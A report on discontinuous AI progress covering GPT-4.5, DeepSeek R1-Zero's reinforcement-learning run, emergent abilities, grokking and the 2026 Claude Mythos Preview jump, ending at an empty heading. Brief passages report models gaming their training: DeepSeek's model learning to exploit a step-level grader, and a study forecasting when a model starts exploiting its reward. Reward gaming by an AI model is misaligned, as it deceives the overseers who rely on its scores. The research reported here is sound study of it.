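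The main run probably lasted from about May to September 2024. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for chips, time and prices imply that it cost around $400 million to $500 million. OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, an extract from a newspaper investigation, puts the cost of a six-month run at about $500 million. It also reports that OpenAI made at least two large runs for Orion, and that each fell short of what researchers had hoped. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see the model by mid-2024.

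OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a smaller model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
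| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| Paid programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a lot on factual knowledge, science and maths. Testers preferred its answers in 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of question. But a smaller model that OpenAI was already selling was far better at maths and at repairing software. GPT-4.5 also cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). OpenAI said at the launch that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to software developers.

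The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". The team on the podcast said that people had liked it much more than they expected, and that it had subtle abilities nobody had predicted.

### Whether the scaling laws failed

Scaling laws did not predict a leap from a run of this size, so the notes in *GPT 4.5* go too far in calling the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

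OpenAI raises the version number by one for each increase in scale of about a hundredfold, and the team described GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.3 and a developer increases parameters and text equally, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the error that training can remove. A tenfold increase reduces it by only about 29 percent. GPT-4.5 should therefore have improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and employees who had used it told reporters that the improvement was much smaller.

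Ho and colleagues' capabilities index gives a similar result. They estimated that ten times the compute adds about eight months of progress if training methods stay the same. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so the extra compute alone couldn't match the progress of a field that was also improving its methods. This calculation relies on the tenfold figure for GPT-4.5's compute, which OpenAI has never documented in detail. A leaked draft of its technical report described GPT-4.5 as more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, but OpenAI told VentureBeat that the line containing this claim was inaccurate.

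The team also said that data had come to limit some parts of the work more than compute did. When text runs short, a developer can still add parameters, but that doesn't reduce the part of the error that depends on the amount of data.

OpenAI was good at forecasting a model's average error at predicting text. The team said that lower error makes a model more intelligent, but in ways that are hard to describe precisely.

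### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training models to reason.

Until around September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. They then found ways to make much better use of post-training, and because its budget was small, they had plenty of room to increase it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its simplified example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now needs only $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training.

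OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but a bigger model makes each attempt in reinforcement learning slower and more expensive. The company would have needed more experiments and more training tasks at a time when competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in programming. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because it could improve that one sooner.

The cheaper final run probably didn't make GPT-5 cheaper to develop. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, as researchers ran more experiments to learn how to use the new methods. Epoch AI also expected final runs to grow again, because developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon cost as much as pre-training.

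### The odds that one run produces a jump

The largest training runs in the two and a half years after GPT-4 often didn't produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was another disappointment of 2025. According to Epoch AI, it used over three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but didn't clearly beat competitors' best models on benchmarks. Most of the leading models of the period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less training compute than that.

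These cases count against the idea that an expensive, carefully rehearsed attempt tends to make a dramatic debut, as the atomic bomb did. But we can't estimate the odds of a jump from them, because they are well known partly for being disappointing. A fair estimate would require a list of every large run companies started, with each run's forecast and result, and no company publishes such a list.

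Some failures become public only through leaks. OpenAI began work on a model called Arrakis in late 2022, hoping to run ChatGPT more cheaply, and had dropped it by mid-2023. *OpenAI Dropped Work on New 'Arrakis' AI Model in Rare Setback* (Victor and Holmes, 2023) broke the news that October. The model reportedly wasn't as efficient as OpenAI had hoped (Fortune, 2023). If most failures stay hidden, the published models make large runs look more successful than they are. Companies can also hide successes by keeping an unusually good model for their own use or releasing only a smaller version of it.

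Version numbers can mislead in the same way. If the former employees are right, OpenAI planned to call Orion GPT-5 and chose a more modest name after seeing the results. If a company saves whole numbers for its biggest improvements, it will appear to make a big improvement with every whole number. The podcast suggests a more innocent explanation, since a tenfold step would have been called GPT-4.5 under OpenAI's naming convention.

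Even a complete list would leave a lot of doubt, because there are so few large runs. Suppose twenty large runs had produced no jumps. If each had a 14 percent chance of producing one, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A small chance per run also adds up over many runs. If six companies each made three large runs a year, and each run independently had a 2 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump that year would be about 30 percent.

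The runs are unlikely to be independent, though, because one new method can improve all of them. While OpenAI was focusing mostly on GPT-4.5, it was also developing its first reasoning models, which it built by further training GPT-4o and its smaller version. Epoch AI assumes that this further training took between 1 and 30 percent of the compute already spent on those two models. By the time GPT-4.5 came out, the reasoning model o3-mini was scoring more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in competition maths.

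## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a large gain within one run, and how sudden such gains are

OpenAI sold its first reasoning models without publishing how it trained them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that worked about as well and explained its method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The fullest account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. It describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent in one training run of a little over eight days.

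### How the run worked

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model already pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Companies normally then train such a model on many worked examples of good answers. The R1-Zero team skipped that stage because they suspected human examples would limit the ways of reasoning the model could find.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists about 80,000 reasoning questions, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning before its answer, regardless of what the reasoning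 said.

At each training step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, the training program gave that attempt the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and they differ in nothing else. Each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then shifts the model towards the high-scoring attempts and away from the others, within limits on how far a single step can go. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that question.

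DeepSeek had tried more elaborate methods. One was a tree search like AlphaZero's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team couldn't train a good enough evaluator of unfinished answers. Another rewarded each step of the reasoning, but that required someone to define a step, and the model learned to exploit the grader.

### A steep curve with one obvious jump

The contest was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high-school students. Human competitors averaged about 38 percent. R1-Zero passed that level during training, and it reached 86.7 percent when it answered each question several times and gave its most common answer.

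Most of the change happened gradually over thousands of training steps. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the model soon answered 90 to 95 percent of the easier ones correctly, while its accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55 percent to 90 percent over the run. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" gradually became five to seven times as common.

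One word, "wait", followed a different pattern. The model hardly used it early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and began using it heavily after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues quote a passage in which the model interrupts its own algebra to start again, which they call an "aha moment".

The model's score and the length of its answers also jumped at step 8,200, because the researchers had just doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The model could then finish lines of reasoning that the old limit would have cut off. The higher limit may also explain part of the surge in the model's use of "wait", although Guo and colleagues interpret the surge in their supplement as a sign that the model learns different kinds of reflection at different stages.

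The starting score of 15.6 percent makes the gain look larger than it was for DeepSeek, because the company's DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but ordinary post-training, already scored 39.2 percent. The gain was also narrow. In the table below, R1 is the version DeepSeek released, which had further stages of training to make it readable and more generally useful.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
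|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% | – |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at maths and science, no better at repairing software, and far worse at following instructions. It also sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempt took too long. A maths answer takes almost no time to check, so here the speed of trial and error did affect which abilities improved.

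Memorising old contest questions doesn't fully explain the maths gain. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the training, R1 scored 75 percent and o1 scored 80 percent.

### What $294,000 paid for

R1-Zero's run used 512 chips for about 198 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $202,000. Preparing examples for R1 cost another $10,000, and the rest of R1's training cost $82,000, for the widely reported total of $294,000.

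These costs exclude the base model, which cost about $6 million to train, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites other estimates, from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Even if the base model cost only $6 million, R1-Zero's run cost about 3 percent as much.

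The total also leaves out the experiments. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their AIME scores barely improved, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. A model with about 30 billion parameters did well enough that the team scaled up to the full 671 billion. DeepSeek thus followed the usual practice of testing on smaller models first, but the results from the two smallest wrongly suggested that the method would not work at full scale.

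The base model mattered because reinforcement learning can only reward a good attempt after the model has made one. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it collected by accident. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. If they are right, the cheap reinforcement learning run produced a large gain partly because the expensive pretraining run had already developed most of the underlying ability.

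### o1 came first, and copies came quickly

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. The December version of o1 scored 79.2 percent on the AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. R1-Zero was therefore a large jump for DeepSeek but not for the field. If AI performance on competition maths had a discontinuity, it came with o1.

Four months is a short lead for a method that OpenAI kept secret. DeepSeek may not have needed o1 as a hint, and the two companies had apparently reached similar ideas at about the same time. DeepSeek's supplement describes an experiment, done before o1's launch, on a 7-billion-parameter model that another company had specialised for mathematics. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for that company's finished version.

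After DeepSeek published its method, others reproduced it on a small scale within days. Before the end of January, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had used it to teach a 3-billion-parameter model an arithmetic game for about $30 of computing, and the company Hugging Face had begun an open project to rebuild the whole recipe. Neither had reproduced R1. The Berkeley result showed that the method could work on one narrow task, which is much easier than matching R1's scores.

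Copying R1's reasoning also took less compute than rediscovering it. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 percent on the AIME. A second model of the same size, trained only to imitate 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with R1, scored 72.6 percent.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

R1-Zero improved during one run, whereas an older argument concerns jumps between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

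"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, even as compute increased tenfold several times, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

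Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo answered in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". An all-or-nothing test is the simplest case. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of success is

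$$P = p^{\,n}$$

For a task with ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

From the first row to the second, the model becomes 1.6 times as likely to get each step right and about 110 times as likely to complete the whole task. On a test of 100 such tasks, the weakest model would probably score zero, so a researcher would see no sign that it had any ability.

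Wei and colleagues had already noticed this effect. On six of their tasks, small models gave higher probabilities to the right answers even while their scores stayed near zero. But the researchers thought this was at best a partial explanation, because scores also jump on some multiple-choice tests, which have no long chain of steps to get wrong.

A multiple-choice score is still all-or-nothing for each question, so *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced it with two smoother measures, the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all the probabilities. On two large collections of exam questions, both measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training error fell below a certain level, and then improved. Schaeffer's group also left some cases unexplained, since about 8 percent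 of the most jump-like tests in one large collection still jumped under smoother scoring.

So the critique accounts for many emergent abilities but not all of them. It also matters less to someone who needs the whole task done, because a single error can stop a program from running or invalidate a proof. If AI systems improve steadily at each step of a research project, the number of projects they can finish alone could still rise suddenly.

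### Grokking

Some jumps occur while a single model is training. The best-studied is grokking, in which a model learns its training examples almost perfectly, seems to stop improving, and much later learns to handle new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against calling every late improvement grokking. Its definition requires near-perfect accuracy on the training examples first, and on unseen examples only much later.

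The standard experiment uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and test it on the others. The network soon memorises the sums it has seen, but does little better than guessing on the rest. After many more passes over the same examples, its test accuracy rises sharply.

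Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023. It had learned to treat each number as an angle around a circle, and to add two angles with identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b, \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{m}$$

where *k* is a whole number. Going once around the circle brings the answer back to the start, as on a clock. Nanda's group then worked out how to measure this method inside the network and applied the measurements to saved copies from earlier in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, describes the result. The general method had been growing gradually throughout the long plateau. Test accuracy jumped when the method was complete, and the network then discarded its memorised answers.

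A common explanation is that memorising is quick to learn but needs large parameters, which training usually discourages with a penalty called weight decay. The general method gets the same answers with smaller parameters, so it slowly replaces memorising.

Like Fermi's measurements of the pile, Nanda's showed steady progress towards an abrupt change. But the physicists had their theory in advance, whereas Nanda's group had to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure.

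Grokking may also be a poor guide to large language models, which see most of their text only a few times. But language models can also change abruptly during training. Given the sequence A B C A B, a trained model predicts C by looking back to what followed A B before. In several small language models, the parts that do this formed between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training. The models suddenly became better at using earlier text, yet their overall error showed only a small bump. Later experiments found that many individual parts can develop this behaviour gradually, and that the change is sharp only in their combined effect.

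### The same run can succeed or fail by chance

Researchers usually train one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds, changing only the random seed.

In one task, the models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs learned to handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

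Suppose a model's chance of acquiring the ability is 20 percent at one size, then 40, 60 and 80 percent at the next three. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires at least the third size. With different luck, the first success could have come at any of the four sizes.

There was still a real threshold, since models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. Some runs began to succeed at three layers, well before most did. The runs still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method didn't cause the split.

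Training large models hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the team approximated it. They took an existing model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most copies scored near zero. With 10 percent, one group scored near zero and another at least as well as guessing. With more than 20 percent, every copy scored at least roughly as well as guessing. A model three times larger did so reliably with only 10 percent. The groups differed mostly in whether the copies had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a modest skill compared with reasoning.

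This evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained small ones, and it may not hold at full scale. The survey cites another comparison of repeated training runs, where abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed a lot. If chance matters in large runs, a company might get an unusually good model and be unable to reproduce it, or abandon a sound training method after one unlucky attempt.

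### Why reinforcement learning can produce real jumps

Schaeffer argues that all-or-nothing scoring can make a model's smooth improvement look sudden. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from the score, so all-or-nothing scoring can change how fast the model actually improves.

In the earlier ten-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time has only a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts at a question, so it learns from almost none of the questions. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, the chance is 84 percent. Once the model succeeds often enough to be rewarded, it improves and then succeeds more often.

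*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically for a simplified model trained on short and long tasks together. The model masters the short tasks first. On tasks of the next length up, it gets almost no reward for a long time, and the few rewards it does get come mainly from lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, which teach it little. Meanwhile, training on the shorter tasks keeps improving the skills that the longer ones also need. When these skills become reliable enough, the score on the longer tasks rises from near zero to near mastery within a few rounds.

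*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments, where a 4-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model from a different family both improved abruptly after long plateaus. The tasks included programming puzzles and simulations of bouncing balls. The paper concludes that models can discover new procedures through reinforcement learning, as well as sharpen ones they already have. In one run, performance eventually collapsed when training continued after the jump.

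R1-Zero didn't show this pattern on the AIME because the base model could already solve some of the problems, so it had successes to learn from. The plateaus occur on tasks that a model almost never completes. As companies train models on longer projects, more tasks may start out this hard, unless developers mix in easier versions or reward partial progress.

### How far ahead developers can see a jump

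Scaling laws don't predict when a particular ability will appear. To estimate this, researchers can take several small models that seem to lack the ability and give them extra training on the task. This makes the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would, and the researchers measure how much earlier for different amounts of extra training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this method has predicted whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times the compute. OpenAI's step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was larger, at about ten times the compute.

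Developers can also count rare successes. A model that completes a task once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a short test, but 10,000 tries should produce about ten successes. The survey describes a related method for estimating the risk of harmful behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The method uses a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many.

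Forecasting within a reinforcement learning run is less developed. One study tried to predict when a model was about to start exploiting its reward instead of getting better at its task. When comparing a case where this happened with one where it didn't, the study's formula ranked the first as riskier 82 percent of the time. The formula is useful as a warning, but it would miss cases or raise many false alarms.

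Measurements inside the network might give earlier warning, since the general method in a grokking network develops long before test accuracy rises. But in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers have waited for the ability to appear, found the parts of the network responsible, and then traced those parts back through saved copies of the model. The survey calls for tests that predict an ability before it appears, and it finds such forecasting underdeveloped for the abilities that matter most to safety.

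## Claude Mythos Preview: measuring a jump in a 2026 model

While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, it saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting its own staff use an early version widely. Staff began using it on 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available.

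The main reason was computer security. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them with very little human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access for security work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security, so the skill was apparently a by-product of general improvement.

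Anthropic described the model's test scores as "a striking leap". Few outsiders could check this, and much of the evidence still comes from the company.

### How far above the line

Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the capabilities index that Ho and colleagues devised. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones. On this index, the best Claude models' scores had risen in a nearly straight line since Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

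To test for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the second slope by the first. This ratio depends heavily on where the second line begins.

| Second line begins at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

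The later slope in the last row depends on just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the slope would have been about half as steep, so the row doesn't reliably show that AI progress sped up more than fourfold.

The distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure of the jump. Read by eye from Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 points and Mythos Preview about 161. At the old rate of 15.5 points a year, that eight-point gain would take about six months. It took two, so the jump was equal to about four months of extra progress at the old rate.

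Anthropic later published figures that allow a better check. In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year:

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6}\times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

The chart reading is therefore fairly reliable. However, the steepest slope in the table, 67.4 points a year, would give a gain of 11 points over two months rather than eight. This may be partly because a fitted line needn't pass through the models' actual scores.

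Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this strong, so the uncertainty in its score is large. Anthropic's 95 percent interval for the best version of Mythos Preview runs from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 above. That range alone would put the lead anywhere from about three months to nearly nine. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index on random selections of 80 percent of the same benchmarks. Anthropic says its biggest doubt is whether a different reasonable choice of benchmarks would have changed the result.

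Four or five months is a modest discontinuity by historical standards, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

### What outsiders measured

Breaking into a computer system takes two skills, finding a flaw and exploiting it, and Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found good public evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws but not in finding them.

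Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index and fitted a line to the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months.

The benchmarks for finding flaws had all become too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws reported at 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly already scanned it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer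 saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected one.

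AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the length of security tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview was well above that trend. AISI couldn't determine how far above, because the model completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

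METR had a similar problem when it tested an early version in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of its 228 tasks were long enough to test that range, according to tokenfeed. METR (2026) had also reported a wide interval for Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over 20, with an estimated horizon of about four hours and 49 minutes.

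The interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, or roughly 11 months of progress if horizons double about every four months. The measurement is therefore compatible with a large jump or none at all. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours, only slightly less than 16.

METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, is more informative here because the tasks are shorter. According to gentic.news, Alex Albert of Anthropic said that an early version of Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on this measure as the next best model. One doubling equals about four months of progress, which is close to the result from Anthropic's index. Even so, AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

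### A larger model or better research

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the researchers involved and concluded that the AI models of the time had given them little help. It shared more detail with outside reviewers but would not describe the research publicly. Staff later reported that using Mythos Preview made them much more productive, but this came too late to explain how Anthropic built the model.

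Other people suspected a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Opus, and Todd took this as a sign that it was about five times the size. A model five times larger, trained on the same amount of text, needs five times the compute. At Ho and colleagues' rate of about eight months of progress for a tenfold increase, that would add

$$8 \times \log_{10} 5 \approx 5.6 \text{ months}$$

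This is close to the measured lead, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The old trend already includes the yearly growth in training runs, so only compute beyond the usual increase could lift a model above that trend. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed that the run used about 10²⁷ calculations, which is roughly what the industry's long-term trend in compute would predict.

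Price is also a poor guide to a model's size. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, along with a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, yet Fable 5 cost only twice as much to use as Opus. Anthropic didn't disclose Mythos 5's size or training methods either, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

The two explanations are compatible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the system card, suggests that Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of this size usefully. That would count as human research, and it would also make a larger run worthwhile. OpenAI's disappointing experience with GPT-4.5 shows that size alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

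Todd also doubts that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to cause the jump. He thinks it more likely that the jump was a single unusual result, or that it came from an unusually large training run or from Anthropic catching up with competitors.

### Comparison with other companies' models

Anthropic's own table of results shows that some of the jump was catching up.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
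|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 82% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| Mathematical proofs (USAMO 2026) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 56.8% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |

Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher than Opus 4.6 on mathematical proofs, but only about two points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On software repair, it led every other model in the table by at least 20 points.

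Ramez Naam, another commentator, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale to compare companies. On that scale, Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models but not for the best models from all companies. Earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview scored slightly above them. Todd adds that a scaling error probably made its converted score a little too high, so it may be even closer to the overall trend. The conversion is uncertain because, according to Anthropic, few models and tests link its internal data to the public data. Greenblatt also questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

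Mowshowitz thinks Claude models should be compared with one another. Mythos Preview presumably shares whatever weaknesses held down its predecessors' scores on the public index, so catching up despite them is a break in the trend. This comparison is the right one for judging how much one company can gain from a new model. But we have to compare models from every company to judge whether the world's best AI suddenly improved, and by that standard the jump in general ability was small or absent.

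OpenAI narrowed the gap in security within weeks. GPT-5.5 finished AISI's network simulation in three of ten attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, but Epoch AI points out that many of the comparisons used that early version, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that Glasswing's partners received in April was stronger. On Epoch AI's security index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, compared with seven for Mythos Preview.

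### Whether the jump lasted

A model can be above the trend because of a one-off jump or because progress has become faster. For models released after a time $t_0$, a simple description that allows for both is

$$C(t) = a + b\,t + J + s\,(t - t_0)$$

where *b* is the old slope, *J* is the size of a one-off jump and *s* is the extra slope. A single new model can't separate *J* from *s*, because either one can be adjusted to fit a single score perfectly. That takes later models.

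Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). It was only one point above the old trend line, and Opus 4.8 in May was also on trend. Anthropic had not lost the gain, since it still had Mythos Preview and both Opus models belonged to a cheaper product line. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took Opus 4.7's result as further evidence that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size.

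Mythos 5 was a better test. By June, Anthropic had refitted its index with new data, and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9 on it. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks.

| Pace after Mythos Preview | Gain expected in nine weeks |
|---|---|
| 13.6 points a year (old trend) | 2.3 points |
| 28.8 points a year | 5.0 points |
| 67.4 points a year | 11.6 points |

The gain matches the old pace almost exactly. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because each score is uncertain by three or four points. The data are also compatible with a doubled pace, but not with the fourfold acceleration. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had continued, "simply shifted up" by the jump.

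Claude Opus 5 followed in July and scored 162.1, level with Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, and Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model cost half as much as Fable 5. So within about four months, Anthropic could get the same general ability from a much cheaper model. Anthropic didn't think Opus 5 showed further acceleration, though it called the picture "not conclusive".

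### When a small gain has a large effect

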